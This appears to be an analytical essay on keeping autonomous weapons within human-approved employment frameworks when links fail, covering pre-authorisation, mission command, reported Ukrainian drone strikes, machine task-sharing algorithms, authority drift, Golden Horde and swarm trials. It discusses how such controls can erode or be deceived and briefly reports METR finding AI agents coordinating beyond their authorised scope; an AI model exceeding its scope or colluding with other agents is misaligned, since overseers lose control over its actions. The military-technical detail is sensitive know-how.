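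A team including the commander, lawyers, technologists and people with operational experience uses simulations to prepare the directive. In the simulations, they can slow down a fast engagement or speed up a slow patrol until a person can follow each decision. Commanding officers sign off the directive before the operation. Devitt suggests that the officer who signs should know the system intimately, while more senior commanders should understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. This would fit the French committee's demand that authority come from the chain of command. This process also makes it harder for a commander to claim ignorance, unless the staff withheld relevant facts. In that case, Devitt argues, the commander did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible.

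Devitt says little about when a directive lapses, only that it covers a specified period. Some rules follow from its purpose. It should expire at a fixed time, because the facts behind it go out of date and an officer could otherwise still be relying on it months after signing it. It should also stop applying if the conditions the staff assumed no longer hold, or if engineers change the software after the simulations. Once the link returns, the weapon should report what it has done and go back to asking for approval.

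Devitt admits that the medical precedent is not very encouraging. She cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients did not foresee and patients' decisions change with their condition. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will not depart from the agreement. But keeping to the agreement whatever happens is part of the problem. A doctor or relative at the bedside can see when a patient wrote a directive with a different situation in mind. Nobody makes this check for weapon C, so its directive needs narrower conditions than a medical one.

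Devitt leaves specific legal and ethical limits to each state and does not endorse any particular weapon. She claims that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should record why and state what the weapon may do.

It is unclear whether G7 permits this, because the French wording may require live approval even for a framework that staff prepared in advance. The case for permitting it is stronger if the original framework includes launchers, with a duty to ask whenever the link works. Losing the link then removes the duty to ask but does not add a target. If the framework instead covered only radars and expanded when contact failed, a crew who found asking inconvenient could gain wider permission by switching off the radio.

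### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews have used a simple form of pre-authorisation for decades. NATO and American forces give them one of three weapons control statuses:

- Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.
- Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

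A higher commander sets the weapons control status for an area and a period, so a crew that loses contact still knows what it may do. American doctrine has used the term "autonomous operation" for a human crew that has lost all communication with higher levels. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets.

A crew that cannot identify an aircraft holds fire under weapons tight but may shoot under weapons free. By choosing the status, commanders decide in advance who bears the risk of a doubtful identification. The law of war still applies under weapons free, and commanders can normally use that status only where they have good reason to think that no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

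Weapons A, B and C search on land near a hospital, where most objects are neither hostile nor friendly. A literal weapons free order would let them attack a bus, which would be unlawful. Weapons tight is closer to what their commander wants, but "hostile" is too broad, because it covers every enemy lorry as well as the launcher. Air-defence crews can work with these short orders because they have extensive training and standing rules about what counts as hostile. For a munition, somebody has to write those rules into the software or the employment framework.

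### Mission command

Armies also deal with broken contact by relying on subordinates' judgement. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which has the same main title as Devitt's paper, traces the practice to the Prussian army about 150 years ago. Mission command is now NATO's overall philosophy of command. It depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired result. In Australian doctrine, acting independently within the limits of that intent is called "disciplined initiative".

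Suppose a lieutenant has orders to seize a bridge so that tanks can cross the river at dawn. She finds the bridge destroyed and cannot reach her captain, but there is a shallow crossing a kilometre upstream. If she secures the crossing instead, she departs from the letter of her order but does what the captain wanted. Most armies that practise mission command would praise her.

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat uncrewed systems similarly. They argue that constant human supervision depends on communication links that an enemy can attack, and that it removes much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. The commander would keep authority over the mission, while the machine decided how to carry it out within tested limits.

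A fictional rescue illustrates the idea. An uncrewed ground vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to surgery along a partly covered route. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message reaches him partway through.

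The vehicle's detour was sensible, because a wounded man was on board and waiting in front of a tree could have killed him. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the loss of contact as a reason for the vehicle to use more freedom and relax constraints that its commander had set. That is a dangerous rule for a weapon. If the soldier's commander had disliked the detour, he could have ordered the vehicle back. If weapon C had treated its limits the same way and attacked the launcher, disapproval afterwards would have changed nothing. Approval afterwards would not have been validation either, because validation by definition comes before a change takes effect.

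### Can a machine adapt the means without choosing new aims?

A defender of mission command for weapons could say that a machine should be free to choose the means as long as people choose the aims. This works well for many decisions. Weapon A can fly around a storm, approach from the north instead of the south, or wait for smoke to clear without changing its commander's aim.

Letting a machine choose the means to its commander's aim works much less well for targets. Suppose the commander has explained that the radars must be out of action so that friendly aircraft can cross safely at noon. The missile launcher also threatens those aircraft, so destroying it would serve the same purpose. Destroying a power station that supplies the radars, or killing off-duty crew members in their barracks, might serve it too. An algorithm given only the goal of protecting the aircraft might rank the power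 station first. Destroying nearly any military target is a means to some further aim, so a rule that lets machines choose the means puts almost no limit on what they may attack.

The lieutenant could reason in the same way, but she knows the law, has some idea of what her captain would find unthinkable, and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and that complex surroundings make a machine more likely to misread the intent. They still conclude that disciplined initiative can apply to machines if it is "functionally bounded". Their conclusion revises a more doubtful 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, published by the Association of the United States Army. Their main support is the rescue story, which they wrote themselves. It illustrates their idea but is not evidence that a machine can carry it out.

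Developers could test for the problem in simulation by changing the weapon's stated purpose, but not its list of permitted targets, and seeing whether it starts attacking other kinds of object. If it does, it is choosing targets based on the purpose, and the list no longer limits it.

The commander's intent can still be useful if the weapon uses it only to narrow what it does. For example, if the aircraft have already passed, there may be no reason to attack the last radar, and A could hold its fire. A could also use the intent to choose which approved radar to attack first. Such a mistake may spare a radar that should have been destroyed, which can be serious, but it doesn't put a new category of people or objects at risk.

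With these limits, mission command for weapons becomes largely pre-authorisation. People approve the kinds of target in advance, and the machine adapts its route, timing and order of attack. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people and to spell out many more options and decision paths. She also recognises the drawback of detailed orders, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. A detailed order can leave a weapon unable to respond to something the people who wrote it missed. For munitions searching near a hospital, failing to respond is usually better than improvising an attack.

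### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Two recent reports from Ukraine concern attacks without a link, though neither clearly describes a weapon that lost contact by accident.

The Oxford Internet Institute lists a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026 headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who said he had supplied the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him from a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He described a single test with ten quadcopters about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal placed the test near Bakhmut and gave the reported death toll as two Russian soldiers.

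The evidence for Kokhanovskyy's claim is thin. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the New Scientist article, he was not at the test and there was no footage from the drones. People inferred the deaths afterwards, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in autonomous drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. None of this shows he is wrong, but a later article in Small Wars Journal (2026) was right to treat the claim as unconfirmed.

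The accounts also differ on what happened to the link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says the drones were "cut off" from it, while the later Small Wars Journal article says they cut it themselves. Lrytas reports that they never had a link. If Lrytas is right, the drones did not have to decide what to do when contact failed, because the people who launched them had already decided to send them without contact.

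The Ukrainian drones were ordered to destroy anything they encountered in a given area. Even if a commander approved that order, it barely specified a target. It might have been lawful if the Ukrainians had good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers and equipment were there, but the drones could not have recognised that a civilian was not an intended target. The order also appears to have made no exception for a soldier trying to surrender.

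### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is much stronger. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software had selected the drone's final target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

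According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer on board the drone. The computer was unencrypted, so they could read its terrain images for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Air-defence officials had detected no radio traffic from the drone's group of about six. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the newspaper's report, adds that commanders first inferred autonomy from the Nvidia modules and the lack of antennas, and that investigations later confirmed it.

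A missing antenna is weak evidence by itself that a drone chooses its own targets. A drone without one may be flying to fixed coordinates or receiving its pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable. Outlook India points out that a drone can also resist jamming without being autonomous. The code is better evidence because it links the cameras to particular kinds of target, but the assessment comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Investigators believe the drone was aiming for propane tanks, which is also an inference.

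People had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and its software apparently chose only what to hit there. That made it an autonomous weapon system in the ordinary sense. Some headlines called it "fully autonomous", but under the French committee's definition, a fully autonomous weapon must be able to change its own rules, and nothing in the reports suggests that this drone could.

The drone also seems to have killed people without reaching its selected target. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Better target recognition would not have saved them. A person watching its camera might have steered it away, but the drone had no link to an operator. People decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and their order would need a legal justification however well the software carried it out.

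Both cases suggest that "loss of contact" describes the problem too narrowly. If the reports are correct, someone chose to launch weapons that nobody could call back. A rule that covers only links that fail during a mission would not apply to such weapons.

### How detailed the order has to be

A weapon that cannot reach its commanders is obeying them only if their prior order already specifies what it may attack. One way to check is to give the order to two officers who know what the weapon's sensors can measure, describe objects it might encounter, and ask which ones it may attack. The order is specific enough if both can answer without guessing how the software will interpret the commander's purpose. If they have to guess, command has left the decision to the weapon.

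An order to attack "air-defence radars in this area before noon" passes for weapons A, B and C if the software can reliably recognise them. An order to attack "whatever threatens our aircraft" fails on land, because the officers could disagree about whether the launcher, the power station and the barracks are threats. A ship's crew could use almost the same words for a gun that fires only at fast objects coming straight towards the ship, because speed and direction largely settle what counts as a threat. The detail an order needs therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon.

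The order "Destroy anything in this area" passes the test in a sense, since both officers would answer yes every time, so the test isn't enough. Someone in the chain of command must also have judged that attacks on everything the order covers would be lawful and worth their likely consequences. An officer can make that judgement about military radars in a small area for an hour, but could make it about "anything" only where almost certainly nobody but the enemy is present. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people. Such a map helps, but the commander still has to know what is inside the area it marks.

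An order doesn't have to foresee everything that happens in war if the weapon treats whatever the order leaves out as forbidden. The staff must precisely describe the permitted attacks and the signs that cancel permission, but they don't have to imagine every other object on the battlefield. For example, weapon C may not attack the missile launcher unless the order permits it.

The weapon still cannot detect some events. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after the jamming starts, A will keep attacking radars as ordered, even though its commander no longer wants it to. More detailed orders about radars would not help. The commander can only limit the damage beforehand, by making the permission expire soon after contact fails, or by not launching a weapon that lacks a reliable link when a ceasefire seems likely.

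## When may one weapon give another a new task?

Jamming may cut weapon A off from its commander but leave its short-range radio link to weapons B and C working. A could then still send B the location of a radar it has found, or take over C's target if C crashes. Software would be assigning targets when no person could take part in the decision.

The weapons need some way to give each other tasks even when the link to headquarters works. The commander launched three munitions at radars whose positions nobody knew, so nobody could decide in advance which munition should attack which radar. G8, the French guideline on one weapon tasking another, lets the munitions divide the radars among themselves within the initial employment framework, but the chain of command must validate anything outside it. Some methods of sharing out tasks make this rule easier to build into a group of weapons than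 others.

### How machines share out tasks

The simplest method uses a central planner, a computer that collects reports from every machine, calculates which should do what, and sends each one its task. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes such a planner in CARI, a swarm of defensive drones that the company demonstrated at a US Army event. When a radar detects hostile drones, a management module works out where to block them and assigns each defending drone a place in the barrier. People can supervise a central planner fairly easily, because every task passes through one point. But if the enemy destroys the planner or jams its link, no drone gets a new task.

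Alternatively, one weapon in the group can act as leader and assign tasks to the rest. It flies close to the others, so its signals have less distance to cover. If the leader crashes, another weapon can take over, but its software must detect whether the leader has crashed or only stopped transmitting. If the software mistakes silence for a crash, the group may have two leaders giving the same weapon different tasks.

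Machines can also share tasks by bidding for them. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a method for networks of computers, which he called nodes. He worked at a Canadian defence laboratory, but his main example was a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. The method has four steps:

1. A node with a task announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly, lists the conditions a bidder must meet, and gives a deadline.
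2. Nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received. When they are free, they bid on the most suitable one and describe their relevant capabilities.
3. The announcing node ranks the bids and awards the task. It becomes the task's "manager", and the winner becomes the "contractor".
4. The contractor may split the task and award parts of it to other nodes, for which it is then the manager.

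No node has a permanent rank under this protocol, since any node can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another. That makes the network hard to disable, but a task can also end up many nodes away from the one that first announced it. Smith also let a bidder request a procedure it lacked. If A announced an attack on the missile launcher and B had no software for recognising launchers, B could ask A to send some.

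The Defense Ethics Committee warned that describing weapons in anthropomorphic words is misleading, and "bid" is one of those words. A bid is only a message with a number or description, which software produces by a rule that people wrote.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which assigns tasks without a manager. Each vehicle calculates a score for every task it has on record, for example the value of a target minus the cost of reaching it. It then looks at the tasks for which its bid beats the highest bid it has received, and adds the one that raises its total score most to a list called a bundle. It repeats this until the list is full or it can win no more tasks.

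The vehicles then share their records of the highest bid for each task and the vehicle that made it. A vehicle that has lost a task drops it and every task it added afterwards, because the scores of those later tasks assumed that it would also carry out the lost one. The vehicles repeat both phases until nothing changes. Munitions that destroy themselves when they attack need only the simpler version, in which each vehicle takes one task.

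Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with no two vehicles holding the same task, even if the vehicles have different information about their surroundings. They also proved that the total score is at least half the best possible score. Both results require that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same vehicle, and that messages can reach every vehicle, either directly or through other vehicles. The guarantee about the score also assumes that all the vehicles have accurate information.

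An invented example shows why the guarantee is only half. Suppose A and B can each attack once, and their software gives two radars these scores:

| | Radar 1 | Radar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 10 | 9 |
| Weapon B | 9 | 0 |

A bids 10 for radar 1 and wins. B cannot reach radar 2, so it gets nothing, and the total is 10. If A had taken radar 2 and left radar 1 to B, the total would have been 18.

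These guarantees don't cover whether the weapons should attack the things on the list. If somebody enters the hospital as a task with a high score, the algorithm will still efficiently assign exactly one weapon to attack it. Designers can add rules, though. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* extends the bundle algorithm to cases in which the rules of engagement dictate how vehicles must cooperate. The vehicles eliminate any task whose strict requirements they cannot meet. This would suit a rule that one drone may strike only while another tracks the target, and designers could use a similar filter to remove every task outside the employment framework before bidding starts.

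### Three hand-overs in the example

Suppose B's engine fails while B is heading for a radar inside the mapped area. A, which has no target yet, takes over the radar as its target. G8 permits this without a new approval because the change stays within the framework. A must still comply with the ban on strikes near the hospital, which may be harder from its position than from B's, and must recognise the radar with its own sensors.

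In a second case, A detects a radar a kilometre outside the mapped area. B is closer and has more fuel. Under G8, A must not be able to send B there until the chain of command has validated the mission. A may report the radar to headquarters, and it could probably send B the coordinates too, because information about an object is not a mission. But B's software must treat the message only as information. If B automatically heads for every radar that another weapon reports, A's message would in practice give B a new mission without validation.

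In the third case, C has found the missile launcher but is low on fuel, so it signals A to attack the launcher. G8 forbids this without validation. It is less clear whether G8 also applies when C requests only a photograph. The rule covers any mission outside the framework, not only attacks, so on a strict reading the photograph needs validation too. A commander can avoid the problem by including observation in the framework from the start.

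G8 is worded too narrowly for the bidding methods. It refers to one weapon that "assigns" a mission to another, as a leader or one of Smith's managers does. In the algorithm by Choi and colleagues, no weapon assigns anything to another. If C enters the launcher in the shared list and A bids highest, A gives itself the task, and a manufacturer might claim that G8 does not apply. A should still not attack, because it would breach G6 by leaving the framework on its own. But a ministry that turned G8 into a binding rule should extend it to announcing a task and bidding for one.

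### How small changes add up

Hand-overs can also move a mission gradually. Suppose the approved area is a circle with a 2-kilometre radius. Each time a weapon hands over the search, its software moves the circle 500 metres to centre it on the latest radar signal. The receiving weapon compares the new circle with the previous one and accepts it because its designers allowed 500 metres for navigation errors.

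If all the shifts go in the same direction, ten transfers of 500 metres each move the centre of the search area 5 kilometres. Two circles with a radius of 2 kilometres stop overlapping once their centres are 4 kilometres apart, so by then the weapons are searching entirely outside the area their commander approved. Three weapons are enough for this to happen, because the task can go from A to B to C and back to A.

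There are good reasons to expect the shifts to be in one direction. The enemy may be withdrawing its radars along a road, or interfering with satellite navigation so that every weapon makes the same error. Shifts in random directions would partly cancel out, and the typical distance after ten of them would be 500 × √10 metres, or about 1.6 kilometres.

The other limits can also loosen gradually. Ten three-minute extensions add half an hour. The target description might change from "air-defence radar" to "military vehicle with an antenna" and then to "vehicle with an antenna", which includes a television van.

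G8 prevents this drift if designers take "initial" literally. The weapon must then compare each task with the framework that command approved at the start, so even the first shift beyond the edge of the map needs validation. The UN draft of December 2025 was more vulnerable to drift because it covered only significant changes. A state that compared each task with the previous one might never find a significant change.

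### What can go wrong between weapons

A task can be out of date by the time another weapon carries it out. If weapon A detects a radar vehicle at minute 10 and weapon B arrives at minute 25, the vehicle could be 7.5 kilometres away at 30 kilometres per hour, and a lorry may have parked in its place. B therefore needs to identify the target again instead of relying on A's coordinates.

Outdated information can be more dangerous when a weapon has missed an order to stop. Suppose the commander calls off the attack on a radar because civilians are sheltering beside it. A and B receive the order, but C is behind a hill and misses it. When C regains contact, it still has the radar on its list and may announce it again as an open task. To prevent this, A and B have to keep a record of the cancellation, pass it to C before they exchange anything else, and treat it as final until a person reverses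 it.

Weapons can also end up with conflicting tasks. The proof that no two vehicles will hold the same task does not cover a group that has split in two. If A is out of contact with B and C, each part of the group may send a munition to the same radar. This could waste a munition, and the second one could arrive after the radar's crew has surrendered or while medics are treating the wounded. The tasks might also have conflicting purposes. Command may have told A to watch a radar because its signals reveal how the enemy's air defence works, while B has won the task of destroying it.

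An enemy that deceives one weapon may be able to misdirect several. The Defense Ethics Committee noted that attackers could deceive systems based on machine learning, tamper with their training data or even take control of them remotely. It added that a lack of ultimate human control over firing could make it easier to divert such systems. B might accept A's mistaken report that a decoy is a radar. Neither bidding method described above checks whether bids are honest, so a hijacked weapon could also protect real radars by submitting the highest bid for each and then never attacking.

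A second look by B helps only if B makes different mistakes from A. Suppose a decoy fools each weapon 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it fools both in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or 0.25 per cent. If A and B run the same software on similar images, the decoy may fool both in nearly 5 per cent of cases, so B's check would catch almost none of A's mistakes.

Machines can act together beyond their assigned task even without enemy interference. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had coordinated with one another outside their authorised scope.

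Finally, investigators may be unable to find the person behind an attack. The Defense Ethics Committee already considered this difficult with a single ship's gun that selects and fires at its own targets. If such a gun destroyed a friendly or civilian aircraft, investigators would have to find out who decided to use it in those surroundings, whether that person knew it could make such an error, whether its use followed doctrine, and whether designers had documented the risk. If several weapons had passed along and altered a task, investigators would also have to find out which parts of it a person had approved. If C split a task from A and awarded half of it to B, B's memory might contain only C's name. Smith's protocol makes this worse in one respect, because it lets a manager and a contractor shorten their messages by using a private language.

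### Limits on passing on authority

One remedy is for every receiving weapon to check a new task against the original framework instead of relying on the sender. Before launch, command can add a digital signature to the framework, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but every weapon can verify. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the text. When weapon A sends weapon B a task, B verifies the signature on its stored copy of the framework and checks the task's target type, area, time and constraints against it. If any of these falls outside the framework, B rejects the task or refers it to command.

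The signature shows who set the limits, although an enemy who stole the key could sign a framework of its own. It doesn't confirm that an object is a radar, so a decoy inside the area would still pass. Signing a broad framework also doesn't make it narrower.

A further rule is that no weapon may pass on more authority than it holds. Let P₀ be everything that command has authorised, as a set of permitted combinations of target type, place and time. If A passes on a task with the permissions P₁, then P₁ must lie within P₀. If B passes the task on with the permissions P₂, those must lie within P₁, and so on:

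P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

However many transfers there are, the last set still lies within the first. In the drifting circle example, the rule makes each weapon cut off whatever lies outside the area it was entitled to search. The area shrinks with every shift, and after eight shifts of 500 metres in the same direction none of it is left, so the mission ends instead of arriving 5 kilometres away.

This rule needs an addition for when command limits the number of attacks. Suppose command lets A attack one radar, and A passes that permission to both B and C. Each stays within A's permission, but together they may attack two radars. A must therefore lose its permission for an attack when it passes it on, so that it can't pass on the same permission twice.

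The rule also helps with weapon D from another unit, whose framework includes launchers. A has no authority to attack launchers, so it cannot give D any. But it can report the launcher, and D may then attack it under its own commander's authority if D's checks succeed. Investigators would know to ask D's commander about the attack, because A supplied only information.

They can reconstruct all this only if the weapons keep records. A useful entry would list the sender, receiver, time and framework, the task before and after the transfer, the age of the information, and the result of the receiver's checks. Smith's messages already included one useful item, a contract number. Since a munition usually destroys its memory when it explodes, it should send its log to another weapon or to headquarters before its final dive.

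The Defense Ethics Committee prescribed none of these mechanisms, but it said that mapping the people involved and their responsibilities is a necessary safeguard for weapons with decision functions. It also held that a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility. A log entry that reads "task received from weapon A" would therefore be of little use unless it can be traced to a framework signed by a named officer.

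### Delay and lost resilience

Most of these checks should not slow the weapons down, because a computer can verify a signature and compare coordinates in a fraction of a second without contacting headquarters. The long delays occur when a task falls outside the framework and a person has to validate it. These delays result from G7 and G8, not from the technical checks, and people may die as a result if the launcher is about to fire.

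The objection about resilience is more serious. Groups of cheap weapons are useful partly because if the enemy destroys one, the others can carry on. If only B had authority to attack a particular radar and B crashed without warning, B could not pass that authority to A, and the radar would survive. Command can avoid this by authorising the whole group to attack radars in the area. The record that B "has" a certain radar then only prevents duplication, and A can take over that target without a message from B.

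Limits on the number of attacks are harder to reconcile with resilience. Suppose the framework allows the group two attacks, and jamming then separates A from B and C. If both sides may use whatever remains of the allowance, the group might carry out three attacks. Command could instead divide the allowance before launch, for example by giving one attack to A and one to B. The limit then holds, but if A crashes, the group can carry out only one attack, even though C is still flying. No software can guarantee both the limit and full use of the allowance while the two sides are out of contact, so the commander has to choose. Dividing the allowance would be sensible near the hospital.

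Transmitting logs can reveal a weapon's position. Weapons could reduce this risk by storing the logs and sending them in short bursts, but they could lose any logs they had not yet sent.

In some tasks, machines can safely have much more freedom to reassign one another. Lockheed Martin reports that its defensive barrier remained effective after two drones temporarily lost contact, and that the software reshaped the barrier with minimal human input as the hostile drones moved. Most of these reassignments only change where a drone flies. The company says that once the operator switches to another mode, the drones can lock on to individual hostile aircraft and intercept them. Stricter control makes sense for this switch, because a collision is harder to correct than a wrong position in the barrier.

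### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force has tested bombs that divide targets among themselves. For a programme called Golden Horde, its research laboratory, AFRL, modified small glide bombs by adding radios, a device for finding GPS jammers, and software that lets the bombs cooperate. The Georgia Tech Research Institute helped develop the technology, and its *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021) describes the aim as weapons that can update their target selections after launch, for example when a new target appears at the last minute.

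An F-16 released two of the bombs in the first test, on 15 December 2020. According to AFRL (2021), the bombs established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The rules of engagement, which a mission planner had loaded beforehand, gave other targets a higher priority, so the bombs passed over the jammer and together identified the two highest-priority targets. But someone had loaded the weapon software incorrectly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a preset failsafe location.

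The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* treated the flight as the start of an era, while Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called it only a partial success. Scott's judgement is better, since the bombs agreed on targets but did not hit them. They landed instead at a default location that the planners had picked in advance, so the failure also illustrates the value of having people choose such a default.

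Before the second test, the team corrected the software fault and checked the new version in simulations that included the real hardware. The test took place on 19 February 2021 and used four bombs. According to AFRL, the bombs detected a target that appeared during the flight, followed the preset rules of engagement, assigned themselves to several targets, and synchronised their strikes.

In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over a range in New Mexico. AFRL (2021) reported that this time a ground station sent the group a new high-priority target. Two of the bombs made a synchronised attack on one location, and two others made synchronised attacks on separate targets. In G5's terms, this is the most acceptable form of retargeting, provided that the person at the ground station had authority from the chain of command. But an enemy could use the same method to send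 a false target, so the bombs need to verify who sent the message.

Besides the rules of engagement, the main preset limit was a list of approved "plays", which AFRL compares to plays in American football. A play is an established behaviour that a group of weapons can switch on or off under conditions that people have defined beforehand. The weapons can execute only plays on the list. The list controls how the weapons behave together but does not by itself control what they attack, so an approved play such as a synchronised strike could be used against a radar or a bus.

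AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and used only approved plays. Under the Pentagon's directive, however, the classification depends on whether an operator had selected the specific targets, which is unclear from AFRL's accounts.

AFRL had no plans to put the technology into service on this bomb. It also cancelled flights with cooperating decoys and moved the work to the Colosseum, a simulation environment that combines real weapons with virtual copies. The tests showed that bombs can exchange information in flight and divide targets under preset rules. AFRL reported no trial in which one bomb proposed a forbidden target and another refused it, so the reports don't show whether the limits would hold when a weapon had faulty or false information.

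### Swarm trials since 2025

More recent trials have used small drones. On 11 December 2025, the software company Auterion flew ten near Munich: eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, from three manufacturers. SOFREP's *Auterion’s Drone Swarm Demo Shows How Future Wars Will Be Fought* describes them working through a shared list of targets. A shared list makes it easy for one drone to take over another's target, and it matters a great deal who can add to the list.

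On 8 January 2026, American troops in Florida launched four drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that one drone acted as "leader" and guided the other three to their targets. The leader may only have shown them the way to targets that a person had already assigned, rather than giving them tasks itself. A defence official told DefenseScoop that a single operator commanded the three attack drones, but did not specify whether or how the drones used AI. Auterion, which supplied technology for the test, also emphasises the single operator.

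A later Auterion demonstration in Maryland left no such doubt. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report from August 2026, describes an operator who pointed out a tank about 200 metres from five drones and assigned each drone a different part of it. The drones then struck the tank one after another with chalk charges. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that a person currently has to confirm any target the software selects, but that a system without this step is technically possible. The manufacturer and its customers therefore choose to require confirmation, and they could drop the requirement.

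Britain has concentrated on reconnaissance. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, reported eight weeks of army experiments with a swarm of eight drones and presented surveillance as one of the main uses. If one of these drones takes over another's search area by mistake, part of the ground may go unwatched, but nobody is attacked as a direct result. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarm under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In November, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles.

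A British, American and Australian experiment in 2026 came closest to the problem of weapon D, which belongs to somebody else. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) says that information from a British swarm went to a British server, which immediately shared it with American and Australian servers. Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian account of what appears to be the same experiment, adds that software coordinated up to six drones at a time as they scanned designated areas.

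The three armies shared information and training images for recognising objects. The British Army does not mention any country's swarm giving another's a task. It stresses that a swarm needs clear rules about what it may do, set before it acts, and that agreeing on those rules between the three countries was a key part of the work. If a British drone reports a radar and an American munition attacks it, the British report should count only as evidence, and the permission to attack should come from the American commander's framework.

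## Can machine learning change a weapon's rules without an order?

The training images that the British, American and Australian forces shared could also affect what a weapon attacks. If staff retrain weapon A's recognition software on an ally's images, the weapon's order is still "attack only air-defence radars". But the software may now classify some vehicles as radars when it would have ignored them before.

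An order to attack radars is a written rule that a programmer can put into a line of code anyone can check. But what counts as a radar depends on parameters that the recognition software learned in training. Changing those parameters can change which objects the weapon attacks, even though the rule the commander approved stays the same.

### How one rule can pick out different vehicles

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A's software adds up points for three features: 0.50 for a mast antenna, 0.20 for a box-shaped body and 0.25 for camouflage paint. The commander has set a minimum score of 0.80. A radar vehicle with all three features scores 0.95. A television van has the antenna and the box-shaped body but no camouflage, so it scores 0.70 and A leaves it alone.

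The software then trains on new images in which nearly every radar has a box-shaped body, and the points for that feature rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The van now scores 0.80, so A may attack it, although nobody has changed the order or the minimum score.

In this example, an officer could spot the change by reading three numbers. Real recognition software can have millions of parameters, few of which correspond to anything with a name. The Defense Ethics Committee noted that the correlations such software calculates are mostly meaningless to people. Testers therefore have to run the software on objects they have already identified and count its mistakes.

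One measure of the software's performance is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless vehicles that it wrongly classifies as radars. If the area contains 200 harmless vehicles and ten real radars, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives 2 wrong identifications, and a rate of 4 per cent gives 8. An update that raises the rate from 1 to 4 per cent could also help the software find more of the radars.

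| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 4% |
| Harmless vehicles classified as radars | 2 | 8 |
| Real radars recognised, out of ten | 6 | 9 |
| Share of identifications that are wrong | 2 of 8, or 25% | 8 of 17, or 47% |

This change raises the chance that A hits a harmless vehicle from 25 to 47 per cent, if A meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it classifies as a radar. A developer who looked only at the number of radars found would call the change an improvement.

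A common overall measure would miss the problem too. The F1 score combines precision, the share of identifications that are right, with recall, the share of real radars that the software finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The update lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.53 and raises recall from 0.60 to 0.90, but the F1 score stays at 0.67. Anyone who approves an update therefore needs to see the false-alarm rate separately.

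It is debatable whether a weapon that starts attacking television vans in this way has left its employment framework. The framework's wording has not changed, so nothing would trigger the alert that G7 requires for a new framework. But commanders approve attacks on radars because they expect the weapon to attack radars and, rarely, something else by mistake. If learning quadruples the mistakes, the weapon is no longer doing what they approved. It makes more sense to judge the framework by what the weapon attacks than by how the framework is worded. The committee's explanation of G8 supports this, since it treats a change based on learned parameters as a change to a weapon's rules.

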